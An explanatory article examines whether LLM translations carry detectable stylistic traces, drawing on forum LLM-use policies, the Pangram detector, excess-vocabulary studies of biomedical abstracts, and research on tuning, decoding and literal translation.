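# Stylistic traces of AI translation and the reliability of AI-text detectors

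## The claim that AI translation leaves no trace

Developers train a large language model (LLM) to predict the next piece of text, then tune it to follow instructions. The same model can write an essay from a one-line request or translate an essay written by a person. Readers associate LLMs with stock words and phrases, such as "delve" and "a testament to" in English, that the models use far more often than people writing the same kind of text. AI-text detectors, programs that use the text alone to estimate whether a machine wrote it, respond to related patterns. It therefore matters to anyone who writes in one language and publishes in another whether an LLM's translation adds these phrases and patterns.

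*Does translating a post with an LLM affect its rating?* describes a post that its author wrote in Russian, translated with ChatGPT and published on LessWrong, a discussion forum about rationality and AI. The Russian original was among the most liked posts on the author's Telegram channel. The author expected the English version to score 10 to 20 points, but it reached 5, including 2 that came automatically. The author guessed that readers recognised the style of a language model within a paragraph or two, took the post for empty machine output and closed the page.

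Most of the readers who replied did not share the diagnosis. Two wrote that the post did not strike them as LLM writing, though it was oddly hard to read. One of them suspected that ChatGPT had stayed too close to the Russian, so that sentences kept following one another in ways an English reader would not expect. Another reader blamed the title, which in Russian means roughly "How difficult is it to change (oneself)" and in English had become "The Structure of the Pain of Change".

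The suspicion here may have existed only in the author's mind, but forums have begun to use software to check posts for AI writing. In *EA Forum LLM-use policy* (Tremlett and Francis, 2026), the moderators of an effective altruism forum announced that they would scan every post with Pangram, a commercial detector, and label it according to its score, up to "~Entirely AI Written". A commenter, titotal, remarked that readers who notice LLM style without any explanation naturally assume the post is spam, which is a shame when a non-native speaker has used the model only to translate. The disputed prize novels of 2026 were also suspected of being machine-written.

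### Who makes the claim, and on what grounds

Some people have claimed during 2026 that LLMs do not insert their stock phrases when they translate, so an honest translation will pass AI-text detectors. LessWrong's moderators give a version of this claim in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*. Their site automatically rejects posts that score too high in its detection software, unless the author has put the machine-written parts in marked blocks. The moderators recommend that people who are not fluent in English write the post in their own language and then ask an LLM for a direct, word-for-word translation, with no rewriting or embellishment. They report that the result usually reads acceptably and does not set off their detectors.

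The moderators have handled many submissions, which gives their report some weight, but they publish no counts. Their sample is also skewed. If a faithful translation passes the filter, they may never learn that it was a translation. If it fails, it looks like any other rejected post unless its author complains.

The blogger Linch gave much the same advice in a short Substack note on 31 May 2026, responding to complaints that bans on undisclosed LLM use are unfair to non-native speakers. Linch suggests polishing the article in one's native language until one is proud of it, then asking a leading model (the note lists Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro) for a translation that stays reasonably close to the original. Linch says that even the most naive one-to-one translation would not trigger Pangram. This claim is based on personal experience and informal tests, whose results Linch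 admits to not having read very carefully. The note doesn't give the number of texts, list the languages or compare the results with human translations. Linch also suggests that human readers would not object to the style, but says this is a guess. Linch advises authors to disclose the method at the top of the post and link to the original draft, which gives doubtful readers better evidence than a detector score.

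*Translating With AI Does Not Trigger AI Detectors*, by a company that sells book translations, makes the same claim and reports that Pangram scored 495 of 500 samples as human-written. Its evidence and Linch's come almost entirely from one detector, so neither can be generalized to detectors as a whole.

Others expect AI translation to leave a trace. Slator's *Why LLMs’ Stylistic Fingerprints Could Mean More Work for Translation Post-Editors*, a trade-press article for the language industry, predicts that LLMs will carry a recognisable style into translations and that human editors will have to remove it. The article bases this on a study of text that LLMs composed rather than translated. The prediction is plausible, but the study does not establish it, because a model has much less freedom when the source fixes the content and most of the order. On Category Theory Zulip (2026), a chat forum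 for mathematicians, James Deikun objected that chatbots are too strongly inclined to stay in their personas and that this covers up subtleties in what they translate, but he offered no measurements.

### Three claims under one name

"AI translation leaves no trace" can mean that the translation contains no stock phrases, that it contains no statistical trace, or that no detector flags it.

The claim about stock phrases is the mildest, and anyone with both texts can check it. If "testament" appears in the English, a reader can look for its counterpart in the original. A phrase counts against the model only if nothing in the original warrants it.

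The claim that AI translation leaves no statistical trace is much stronger, because it means that no measurement, over any number of pages, could distinguish the model's translations from comparable human work. A statistical trace might lie in sentence length, range of vocabulary or the frequency of ordinary words, and readers might never notice it.

Taken literally, the claim about detectors is even stronger, since it means that no detector would flag the text, and even human writing can fail that test. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) cites an experiment in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English essays written by non-native speakers without AI. Of these, 89 were flagged by at least one detector. In practice, the claim usually means only that a particular detector, at its current settings, passes most translations of this kind. That can be true even when another method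 easily finds a trace.

An invented example shows how the three differ. A German novelist writes *Er latschte zum Bahnhof. Sie stapfte hinterher.* *Latschen* means to shuffle along sloppily, and *stapfen* means to trudge. An LLM returns "He walked to the station. She walked after him." The translation contains no stock phrase, and two sentences are too few to show a pattern. But if the model turns a dozen German verbs of motion into "walk" over the whole novel, a count over three hundred pages would reveal it, provided human translators of the same book kept more of the variety. This is stylistic smoothing, the replacement of varied or unusual wording with common wording, and it is a trace. A detector trained on chatbot essays may still classify every chapter as human-written.

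If the novelist now asks the model to make the passage more vivid as it translates, it might produce "His weary steps towards the station were a testament to a long day." This adds a stock phrase and a long day that the German does not mention. In a chapter of otherwise plain prose, one such sentence may not push the detector's score over its threshold, so the detector would miss the trace. The detector might also flag the two sentences if the novelist translated them with a dictionary instead, even though they would contain no trace of a machine.

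Pangram is a real example of these gaps. The Decoder's *Pangram CEO says language models give themselves away* reports that the program shows users suspicious phrases as clues, but its underlying model, which chief executive Max Spero calls a black box, responds to patterns in how a document is organised. A text can therefore receive a high score even if it contains no phrases from a list of LLM favourites.

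Pangram classes translation as "light" AI assistance, along with spelling corrections and updated phrasing, and separates it from rewriting and full generation. When the company introduced such categories, Spero explained in *Introducing AI Assistance Detection* that users of the free version would see lightly assisted text labelled "Human". In that version, a "Human" result can therefore mean either that the program detected no AI assistance or that it detected some and classed it as light.

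### Four texts that people confuse

Some of the disagreement comes from using one label for different kinds of text. In *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text*, Geng and Poibeau (2025) found that researchers have no consistent definition of "LLM-generated text". Most definitions are broad enough to include paraphrase and translation; one they quote covers any text that a machine has "produced, modified, or extended". They argue that detectors usually target a narrower category, the text that models produce from the most common and direct prompts. The difference between human and machine text is how it was produced, but a detector can examine only the finished text.

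An English text suspected of being AI-written could have been produced in any of four ways. In the simplest, a person wrote it in another language and a machine translated it. The person supplied the ideas, the order and the emphasis, and the machine chose the English words. Linch and LessWrong's moderators have this case in mind.

Many people ask for more than direct translation. "Translate this into English and make it sound professional" may feel like one step to the author, but it lets the model rewrite sentences as well as translate them. An author with weak English cannot easily tell which changes go beyond translation. Some authors want this help. In Category Theory Zulip's *using AI to speak English* (2026), Valeria de Paiva defended AI rewriting as a way for non-native speakers to convey nuances they struggle to express, provided that they know what they want to say and do not parrot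 the model. David Michael Roberts replied that people should not give up on traditional translation tools, imperfect as they are. LessWrong's advice rules out combining translation with rewriting, so what its moderators report about direct translation does not apply to text produced that way.

In AI polishing, a person writes in English, perhaps as a second language, and a model edits the English without translating anything. *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (2025) describes the same situation within Arabic, where a model touches up a person's writing without changing the meaning or adding information, and detectors then have difficulty classifying it as human-written or fully machine-generated. *Are the LLM-writing rules here fair to non-native speakers?* gives a first-hand account from LessWrong, where the moderators removed a post as LLM-generated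 after its author had asked an LLM to review the grammar and phrasing. Such cases are evidence about editing, although people cite them as proof that detectors punish translation. The site's later rules, in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, permit light editing by an LLM but treat a human draft that an LLM has "substantially" edited as LLM output. One moderator puts the line somewhere between changing a few scattered sentences and rewriting several in a row.

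Finally, a machine may have written the text before a program translated it. A student might have a chatbot write an essay and then run it through a translator to evade a detector. Pangram's *Multilingual AI Detector* describes this as a common trick among school students and presents an example that scored 99.99% AI both before and after a double translation, though this is a single example that the company chose. A flag on such a text would be correct, but it would not show how the same detector treats an essay that a person wrote in Polish.

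### Translation systems, translationese and error rates

AI translation can come from an LLM or from a neural machine translation (NMT) system, which is a neural network trained only to translate. An NMT system may flatten an author's vocabulary, but it isn't tuned, as a chatbot is, to answer questions and address users. Findings about NMT therefore may not hold for LLM translation, and vice versa.

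Not every oddity in a translation is a sign of machine translation. Translationese is the name for the features that distinguish translated text from text first written in the same language, whether a person or a machine translated it. *Analysing Translation Artifacts*, by Sizov, España-Bonet and colleagues, starts from this general difference and then compares translations by LLMs, NMT systems and humans. A fair test of the no-trace claim also has to compare LLM translations with human ones, because a human translator may have produced the same differences from original English prose.

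Three numbers describe how a detector performs on a collection of texts. Suppose that a detector checks 1,000 texts, of which a machine wrote 100:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Machine-written | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Human-written | 18 | 882 | 900 |
| Total | 98 | 902 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of machine-written texts in the whole collection, here 100 of 1,000, or 10%. Recall is the share of machine-written texts that the detector flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that it wrongly flags, here 18 of 900, or 2%. People often misread the false positive rate as the chance that a given flag is wrong. In the table, 18 of the 98 flags are wrong, or about 18%, and that share would change with the base rate even if the detector stayed the same.

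All three figures depend on knowing who wrote each text, which can be uncertain. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026), an evaluation of detectors on Kazakh, took its human texts from public sources older than December 2022. Yet about a third of the passages in a sample were defective, and some read so much like machine translation that people may not have written them.

Translations make the same problem worse, because it is unclear whether to count them as human-written or machine-written. For example, the table could also include 50 texts that people wrote and an LLM translated, of which the detector flags 2. If they count as human-written, the false positive rate barely changes, from 2% to 2.1% (20 of 950). If they count as machine-written, because a machine chose every English word, recall drops from 80% to about 55% (82 of 150).

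## How language models come to overuse certain phrases

"Emphasize" is a stock phrase in LLM text because models use it far more often than people do, though a single use is not evidence of who wrote a sentence. To measure such differences, Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, cut news sentences from 2020 and 2021 in half and had GPT-4.1-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, finish each one. Juzek then looked at a twelve-word window in each of 100,000 English endings. Forms of "emphasize" appeared in 5,180 of the model's endings and 16 of the journalists'. "Additionally" appeared in 421 of the model's and none of the journalists'.

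Model and human texts should be compared within one genre, because a model can overuse an expression in one kind of writing and underuse it in another. In *Artificial Epanorthosis*, Boggia (2026) counted "not X, but Y" and its variants in texts by three Claude models. The models used the construction 33.5 times per 10,000 words in speeches, compared with 14.9 for human speakers, but only 1.3 times in informal answers to questions, compared with 8.2 for people. A single figure for all genres would have hidden both differences, although neither is statistically secure given that seven genres were tested.

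### The excess-vocabulary method

Published text rarely carries a label showing whether an LLM helped write it. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2025) looks for signs of LLM use by comparing how often words appear with how often they would be expected to appear based on earlier years. The method comes from epidemiology, where researchers estimated the death toll of COVID-19 by comparing actual deaths with the number expected from earlier years. The corpus was 15.1 million English abstracts from 2010 to 2024 in PubMed, an index of biomedical research.

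For each word, *p* is the share of a year's abstracts that contain it at least once. The expected share, *q*, comes from the years before LLMs were in wide use. For 2024, the method takes the change from 2021 to 2022 and extends it for two more years:

*q* = *p*(2022) + 2 × [*p*(2022) − *p*(2021)]

If the word was becoming rarer, the method holds *q* at the 2022 level, which lowers any measured excess. It skips 2023 because ChatGPT was released in November 2022 and could already have affected abstracts from 2023.

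Suppose a word appeared in 10% of abstracts in 2021 and 11% in 2022. If that trend continued, its expected frequency *q* in 2024 would be 13%. If its actual frequency *p* was 18%, the gap *p* − *q* is 5 percentage points and the ratio *p*/*q* is about 1.4. The gap is more useful for finding overused common words, and the ratio for finding rare ones. "Potential" had a gap of 5.2 points in 2024. "Delves" had a ratio of 28, which could mean a gap of only 0.27 points if a word appeared in 28 abstracts per 10,000 instead of the expected 1.

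By these measures, 454 words appeared more often than expected in 2024, compared with 190 in 2021, at the peak of the pandemic. Nearly all the 2021 words related to subject matter, such as "remdesivir". Of the 2024 words, 379 were matters of style, and two thirds of those were verbs. Medical discoveries don't explain the sudden rise of style words such as "showcasing".

The gap also gives a minimum for LLM use. If the share of abstracts containing "potential" was 5.2 percentage points higher than expected, and LLMs account for the excess, they must have processed at least 5.2% of all abstracts. Counting a single word misses abstracts in which the model didn't use it, so Kobak and colleagues counted abstracts that contained any word from a set. A set of 291 rarer words gave a gap of 13.6 points, and a separate set of ten common words gave 13.4. The average, 13.5%, is their lower bound for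 2024, or at least 200,000 papers a year.

The true share was probably much higher. Some abstracts that went through an LLM would have contained the marker word anyway, and the simple gap leaves them out. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, correct for this. Let β be the share of texts that an LLM wrote or edited, and assume for the moment that every one of them contains the word. Then

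*p* = (1 − β)*q* + β, so β = (*p* − *q*) / (1 − *q*)

If LLMs don't always use the word, β must be larger to produce the same *p*, so this too is a minimum. In December 2025 "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts, against an expected 33%. The gap is 17 points, but the corrected minimum is 0.17/0.67, or 25%. Holzwarth and colleagues chose sets of words to make the bound as tight as possible, and estimate that LLMs had a part in 31% of abstracts in 2024 and 68% in December 2025. For full papers, where signs of LLM use can appear in any section, the December figure is 89%. These estimates come from 1.2 million open-access papers, a different collection from the first study's, but most of the difference between that study's 13.5% and the 31% is due to the method.

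Neither study can distinguish authors who used an LLM from those who picked up the vocabulary by reading LLM text. Both teams expect the effect of reading to be smaller and slower than that of direct use. The expected word frequencies also become less reliable with each year after 2022.

### Where in training the habit arises

A chatbot is first pretrained to predict text, which by itself should lead it to use words about as often as they appear in its training data. Instruction tuning then trains it on sample requests with good answers. In preference training, people compare answers to the same request, and the developers adjust the model to make answers like the chosen ones more likely. If the raters even slightly prefer answers containing "intricate", training on many thousands of comparisons could make the model overuse the word.

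Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, tried to find out which stage of training caused the overuse. They started with 21 words, including "delve", that had spiked in PubMed abstracts without an obvious cause and that ChatGPT-3.5 overused when it wrote abstracts. These words were far rarer in news, Wikipedia and research preprints than in ChatGPT's abstracts, which makes pretraining an unlikely source, though OpenAI has not disclosed its training data. A popular theory held that "delve" came from the English of raters in countries such as Nigeria. Juzek and Ward found no support for it in a collection of regional Englishes, but the collection had only about a million words for most varieties, too few to reliably measure a word that appeared less than once per million words in 2020 abstracts.

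They also compared the base version of Meta's Llama 2 model, which had only been pretrained, with the chat version, which had also undergone both kinds of tuning. Human and ChatGPT abstracts were about equally predictable to the base version, but ChatGPT's were clearly more predictable to the chat version. This suggests that something after pretraining caused the difference, but the test responds to everything in the abstracts, so it cannot show that the 21 words were responsible. An experiment with human raters was inconclusive. Participants showed no significant overall preference and tended to reject abstracts with "delve" in the first sentence, perhaps because they already associated the word with AI.

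In a better-designed follow-up, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) had the base and tuned versions of a small Llama 3.2 model continue 9,853 abstracts from 2020. "Nuanced" went from 0.6 uses per million words in the base version to 51.4 in the tuned one, and "underscore" from 4.3 to 124.9. The tuned version used 814 words significantly more often than the base version did, and 813 of those more often than the human authors had. They then recruited 400 people, 90% of them from Africa and the rest from Southeast Asia, because AI companies often hire raters in poorer countries. The participants chose between abstracts of similar length and content, one of which contained many of these words. Across 4,039 usable ratings, they picked that one 52.4% of the time.

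The theory predicts such a small preference, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. The main test treats all ratings as independent, although each participant gave many. A second analysis accounts for repeated ratings, but it tests whether the preference differs from zero rather than from 50%, the relevant comparison. Its published figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so 52.4% is only 1.5 standard errors above an even split, short of the usual threshold of about 2. The two Llama versions differ in both instruction tuning and preference training, so comparing them cannot separate their effects. Juzek and Ward leave open whether the raters' age, dialect or haste would explain a preference, and they tested only English and one family of models.

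Instruction tuning deserves more suspicion as a cause of overused phrases. *The One-Word Census*, a 2026 comparison of 105 models, put questions with one-word answers to several open models at each stage of training. The largest of these, OLMo 3.1 32B, matched the most common answer among the 105 models 23% of the time after pretraining and 54% after instruction tuning. When asked to pick a word, the base version never chose "serendipity" in 199 answers. The instruction-tuned version did, but later stages, including preference training, reduced the rate to 7% and then 2%. Most of the convergence in this test came before preference training, although picking one word is very different from writing a paragraph.

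Neither kind of tuning produces every habit automatically. *Not X, but When* (2026) examined the Mandarin counterpart of "not X but Y" in twelve open model versions, some before tuning and some after. None used it more than 1.41 times per 10,000 characters, and ten stayed below 0.5, while the human reference rate was 0.94. Models that companies offer through paid interfaces used it between 2.4 and 8.7 times per 10,000 characters. The open models were small, so size may matter, as may training data and methods that the companies keep private.

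Only the developers can examine that private training, and OpenAI has done so for one word. After GPT-5.1 launched, mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175%, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. OpenAI traced the increase to an optional "Nerdy" personality, for which a reward signal had accidentally favored metaphors about creatures. That personality produced 2.5% of responses but two thirds of the mentions, and further training spread the habit to other modes. OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026 and removed the reward. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause, and OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* reports that mentions rose again in that model, which never had the personality. This is much better causal evidence than outsiders have for "delve". It shows that a reward can create a verbal habit that outlasts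 its cause, though not that every stock phrase began this way.

### Habits of grammar

Grammatical habits are harder to edit out than single words such as "delve" because they run through whole sentences. In *Do LLMs write like humans?* (2025), Reinhart and colleagues gave six LLMs the first 500 words of human texts, had them write the next 500, and counted 66 features of grammar and style. According to the summary in *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025), the instruction-tuned models used present participial clauses, as in "The factory closed, *leaving 300 people out of work*", two to five times as often as people. They also used 1.5 to 2 times as many nominalisations, which are nouns made from verbs or adjectives, as in "the *closure* of the factory". Using only the 66 features, a program could identify which of seven sources (the six models and people) a text came from 66%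 of the time, compared with about 14% for guessing. Reinhart's team found that tuned models differed more from human writing than base models did, which again suggests that the later stages of training contribute to these habits.

Newer models show the same pattern. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) reports both habits in every model and genre tested, except in stories by Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

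### Favourites that change with the model

Lists of stock phrases go out of date, and they do not transfer cleanly from one company's models to another's. Juzek ranked words by how much each model overused them and compared the rankings, with a score of 1 meaning an identical order. Two rankings for OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, based on different random samples of sentences, scored 0.96. Its ranking scored 0.92 against that of the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, 0.86 against GPT-4's, 0.85 against that of Anthropic's Claude Haiku, and only 0.46 against that of Google's Gemini Flash. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) mapped whole reviews by six LLMs according to style and found that each model's reviews formed a separate cluster.

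Publicity also affects which words are overused. Earlier research that Juzek reviews suggests that conspicuous markers may decline once people start mocking them, while less famous ones keep rising. Authors can delete a notorious word, and companies can train models to avoid it. But Holzwarth and colleagues found that almost all of the 379 style words from 2024 were still more common in 2025 abstracts than in those from 2022. The absence of "delve" from a recent translation is therefore weak evidence that other overused words are absent.

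Language models also overuse certain words in languages other than English. Juzek examined the 200 words that GPT-4.1-mini overused most in each of 34 languages. Verbs meaning "emphasise" or "highlight", such as German *betonen* and Spanish *subrayar*, appeared in 24 of the lists, and nouns for "importance" or "priority" appeared in 20. Models may acquire these preferences mostly in English and then apply them to words with similar meanings in other languages. If so, a translation out of English could pick up stock phrases as easily as a translation into it.

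### What a source text takes away

In nearly all of these experiments, the model had to generate the content as well as the wording. GPT-4.1-mini, for example, had to complete a news sentence from its first half, and an easy way to finish a sentence about a minister's announcement is "emphasizing the need for cooperation". A translator starts with the whole sentence, so if the Spanish original ends with the announcement, a faithful English version ends there too, without the extra participle clause.

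A translating model still has some choice of words. German *wichtig* can become "important" or "crucial", and *zeigen* can become "show" or "underscore". Tuning may have made the showier word in each pair more likely. This suggests the hypothesis that an LLM translating faithfully should seldom add whole stock phrases but should still favor certain near-synonyms, though less strongly. Asking it to make the translation "sound professional" should bring back more of the phrases, because it gives the model more freedom.

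The hypothesis could fail, because tuning alters a model's probabilities in general and a source sentence may not override them. Comparing the model's translations with human ones can test the hypothesis, provided that "underscore" is not counted against the model where the source text has *subrayar*.

### Why papers by non-native authors cannot settle it

Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that LLMs were used in 37% of 2025 biomedical papers from countries where most people are native English speakers and in 72% of those from other countries. The estimates were 28% for the United Kingdom and 85% for South Korea. These differences alone don't show that translation adds marker words to papers, although many authors outside the English-speaking world do use LLMs to translate.

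But nobody recorded what the LLM did to each paper. In one survey from spring 2024 that Holzwarth and colleagues cite, 40% of researchers used LLMs for help with translation and 38% for proofreading and editing. In another from the same months, 28% used them to edit a paper, 8% to translate one and 8% to write a first draft. Suppose an LLM translated 20 of 100 papers, polished 40 and drafted 10, and 20 more papers than expected contain "crucial". That excess would appear if the LLM added the word to every translation and nothing else, but also if it added the word only to half of the polished papers.

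Polishing could easily produce much of the rise. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that even when LLMs made only minimal edits to human essays, they increased the number of adjectives by 40 to 87% and cut pronouns by 31 to 56%. Comparing countries is harder still because authors differ in what they remove afterwards. Kobak and colleagues point out that native speakers may use LLMs just as often as non-native speakers but be quicker to notice and delete unnatural words.

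Part of the increase might also have occurred with good human translators, who would write the English that journals expect. Many markers are normal academic words, such as "these" and "potential", that non-native authors used to use less. In 2022, 79% of papers from countries without a native English-speaking majority contained at least one word from a fixed list of markers, compared with 92% from English-speaking countries. By 2025, the figures were 95% and 96%.

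## How training and decoding smooth a translation

When an LLM translates, its choice among near-synonyms depends on both its training and the decoding procedure that turns its probabilities into words. People often call the result "smoothing", a term that also refers to two unrelated mathematical techniques.

### Three meanings of smoothing

Older statistical translation systems estimated a phrase's probability by counting how often it occurred in their training texts. Counting alone would give a good phrase that never occurred there a probability of zero, so count smoothing takes a little probability from phrases that did occur and gives it to those that did not.

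Label smoothing is a technique for training neural networks. At each position in a training translation, the model gives a probability to every word in its vocabulary of size *V*, and training pushes these probabilities towards a target. (Real systems use pieces of words, called tokens, but the arithmetic is the same.) Ordinarily the target is 1 for the word in the reference translation and 0 for every other word. With label smoothing, the developers choose a small number *e* and set these targets instead:

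correct word: 1 − *e* + *e*/*V*

every other word: *e*/*V*

With a vocabulary of 50,000 words and *e* = 0.1, the target is 0.900002 for the correct word and 0.000002 for every other word. The targets still add up to 1.

Label smoothing makes the model less confident. Ordinarily, the model can always lower its training error by moving its probability for the correct word closer to 1, but with label smoothing the error starts to rise again once that probability passes about 0.9. The ranking of the words need not change, so the most likely word normally stays the same.

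Developers of NMT systems commonly use label smoothing, according to *The Implicit Length Bias of Label Smoothing on Beam Search Decoding* (2022). It is less common in LLMs. Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025) report in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* that developers have not widely adopted it for instruction tuning, and that memory-saving training code often doesn't support it. In the open models they tested, instruction tuning made the models overconfident, meaning their answers were right less often than their probabilities implied. Label smoothing reduced the problem with almost no loss of accuracy, although it helped small models less. Companies rarely publish their full training methods, so outsiders cannot rule out that a particular commercial model was trained with label smoothing.

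Stylistic smoothing is an effect on the output, as when a dozen German verbs of motion all become "walk". Label smoothing, a training technique, is a poor explanation for this effect because it moves probability away from the most likely word and towards rarer ones.

### From probabilities to words

Decoding, the step that turns a model's probabilities into words, can smooth a translation's style even if the model has learned human usage perfectly. Suppose that in 100 sentences human translators render German *schnell* as "quickly" 60 times, "fast" 30 times and "swiftly" 10 times, and that the model's probabilities match these frequencies. The simplest method, greedy decoding, always picks the most likely word, so it produces "quickly" all 100 times. Beam search, which keeps several promising partial sentences and returns the most probable complete one it finds, has the same tendency.

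Entropy measures the lost variety in bits:

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

The entropy of the word choice is 0.6 × 0.74 + 0.3 × 1.74 + 0.1 × 3.32, or about 1.3 bits, for the human translators and zero for the greedy output, where the word is fully predictable.

Real translations lose less than this because the model takes the rest of the sentence into account. Suppose 25 of the 100 sentences are about driving, and the translators chose "fast" in 20 of them, "quickly" in 4 and "swiftly" in 1. In the other 75, they chose "quickly" 56 times, "fast" 10 times and "swiftly" 9 times. If the model has learned this difference, greedy decoding produces "fast" in the driving sentences and "quickly" in the rest. Entropy falls to 0.8 bits instead of zero, but "swiftly" still disappears because it is never the most likely choice.

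Sampling, in which the program draws each word at random according to its probability, also preserves variety. A setting called temperature, *T*, controls how strongly the draw favours likely words. The program raises each probability to the power 1/*T*, then rescales the results so they add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and lower temperatures bring sampling closer to greedy decoding.

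| Expected result in 100 sentences | "quickly" | "fast" | "swiftly" | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Human translators | 60 | 30 | 10 | 1.3 |
| Greedy decoding, ignoring context | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Greedy decoding, using context | 75 | 25 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Sampling at temperature 0.5, ignoring context | 78 | 20 | 2 | 0.9 |
| Sampling at temperature 1, ignoring context | 60 | 30 | 10 | 1.3 |

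Vanmassenhove, Shterionov and Way (2019), in *Lost in Translation*, found that machine translation systems favour common words over rare ones. They trained statistical and neural systems on the proceedings of the European Parliament and compared the output with the human versions. In the human Spanish, "picture" appeared as *imagen*, *imágenes*, *visión*, *foto* and several other words. Every system used *imagen*, already the most common, even more often and dropped the rarest alternatives. Rare words also became rarer or vanished when the systems translated sentences they had trained on, so unfamiliar material cannot explain the loss.

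Those systems could produce only whole words, which put the neural ones at a disadvantage with rare vocabulary. Vanmassenhove, Shterionov and Gwilliam (2021), in *Machine Translationese*, let the neural systems build words from smaller pieces and still found less variety on all nine of their measures. In French, the best neural system produced the masculine *président* 99% as often as the human text did, but the feminine *présidente* only 41% as often. For most words the effect was much smaller. In Spanish, the same type of system scored less than 2% higher than the human text on a measure of how often a word gets its most common translation.

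Neither experiment separated what the models had learned from how their output words were chosen. Roberts, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Decoding and Diversity in Machine Translation*, did so by decoding the same NMT models in different ways. When they sampled at temperature 1, word frequencies in the German output were about as close to those of human translations as two sets of human translations were to each other. With beam search, the frequencies were further from those of human translations. A simple classifier based on word counts identified beam-search output with over 60% accuracy but could not tell sampled translations from human ones. A stronger classifier, built on a language model, was more accurate on both, but still less accurate on sampled text than on beam-search output. However, sampling lowered the system's BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human reference translation,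 by about 14 points.

Roberts and colleagues also found that label smoothing made sampled translations worse and easier to recognise, but hardly affected beam search. The *schnell* example shows why. With *e* = 0.1, the average training target becomes 54% for "quickly", 27% for "fast" and 9% for "swiftly", and the remaining 10% is spread across the whole vocabulary. Greedy decoding still picks "quickly", while sampling picks an essentially random word one time in ten.

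More recent systems can use some sampling without losing the meaning. In *On Temperature-Constrained Non-Deterministic Machine Translation*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 22 systems, most of them LLMs, translate English sentences into Chinese ten times each at temperature 0.5. The wording varied noticeably, while most systems' scores for meaning stayed close to those for greedy decoding. At higher temperatures, the translations no longer preserved the meaning. Differences between translations of the same sentence do not guarantee a varied vocabulary over a whole book.

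Sampling also cannot restore much variety when training has made the alternative words extremely unlikely. If tuning has changed the probabilities in the example from 60, 30 and 10% to 98, 1.5 and 0.5%, sampling at temperature 1 will produce "quickly" about 98 times in 100. *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* (2026) reports an extreme case from word association, where people and models answer a cue word with the first word that comes to mind. People gave an average of 38.4 different answers per cue. At temperature 2, a Mistral model gave 33.8, but the largest model in the test, from the Qwen family, gave only 2.6.

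Not every LLM has such a narrow vocabulary. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025) measured variety in English and Czech texts that LLMs composed. Several Anthropic models came close to human variety at both temperature 0 and temperature 1.

### The pull towards the source

Greedy decoding and overconfidence favour common wording. But a translating model may also copy the original's phrasing and sentence structure, even where the result is rare or odd in the target language. One reader of the Russian post on LessWrong suspected that ChatGPT had done this.

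*Lost in Literalism* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often it happens, using 200 English documents translated into Chinese and 100 German ones translated into English. The texts came from news sites and the question-and-answer forum Quora, and the English set also included Wikipedia articles and research papers. Five models translated them: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Mistral 7B and two sizes of ALMA, an LLM specialised in translation. Each GPT model also translated them with two additional prompts, which made nine settings and 2,700 translations in all.

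Three expert translators, who did not know which model had produced each text, highlighted every passage that was too literal to sound natural. Some were phrases, such as "gain more quality of life" instead of "improve the quality of life". Others were sentences that kept the source's structure, such as one beginning "This is not acceptable, finds the Italian government". Sentence structure was the more common problem, with about 1,655 cases marked in the English translations, compared with 312 unnatural phrases.

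Li and colleagues counted a document as significantly unnatural if the highlighted passages made up more than 20% of its length. On average across the nine settings, 45.0% of the Chinese translations and 51.1% of the English ones met this criterion. Some of the judgements are debatable, since one published example of unnatural phrasing, "we vacationed in the US", is ordinary American English. The models are also several generations old, and the study left out reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

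The study traced overly literal translation to supervised training, in which a model learns from pairs of source texts and reference translations. The same experts examined 500 examples from ALMA's training data. More than 20% of the translation was overly literal in 40.4% of the English–Chinese examples and 34.2% of the German–English ones. These translations came from standard test collections produced largely by people, so they give a rough idea of how often human translations would exceed the 20% threshold, although a single sentence exceeds it more easily than a whole document. Models may therefore have learned some of their literalness from human translators.

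To test whether such data causes the problem, Li and colleagues trained two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on three versions of the same 31,621 pairs. One version kept the original reference translations, another replaced them with GPT-4's direct translations, and the third used the originals polished by GPT-4. The experts ranked the Llama model's translations from 1 (most natural) to 3. In English, the average rank was 2.3 with the original references, 2.0 with GPT-4's direct translations and 1.7 with the polished references. In Chinese, the averages were 2.3, 2.2 and 1.4. GPT-4's direct translations helped much less than its polishing, so the improvement did not come simply from learning from a stronger model. Automatic estimates of translation quality also rose slightly.

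Polishing the training data also lowered the output's perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to a language model. This held for Chinese, English and four other target languages. In English-to-German translations, for example, perplexity fell from 56.5 to 44.0.

Filtering the data also helped. Li and colleagues ranked the reference translations by perplexity and removed the least predictable ones. Removing 20% improved both perplexity and estimated quality, and perplexity kept improving until they had removed about 40%. Beyond that, both got worse.

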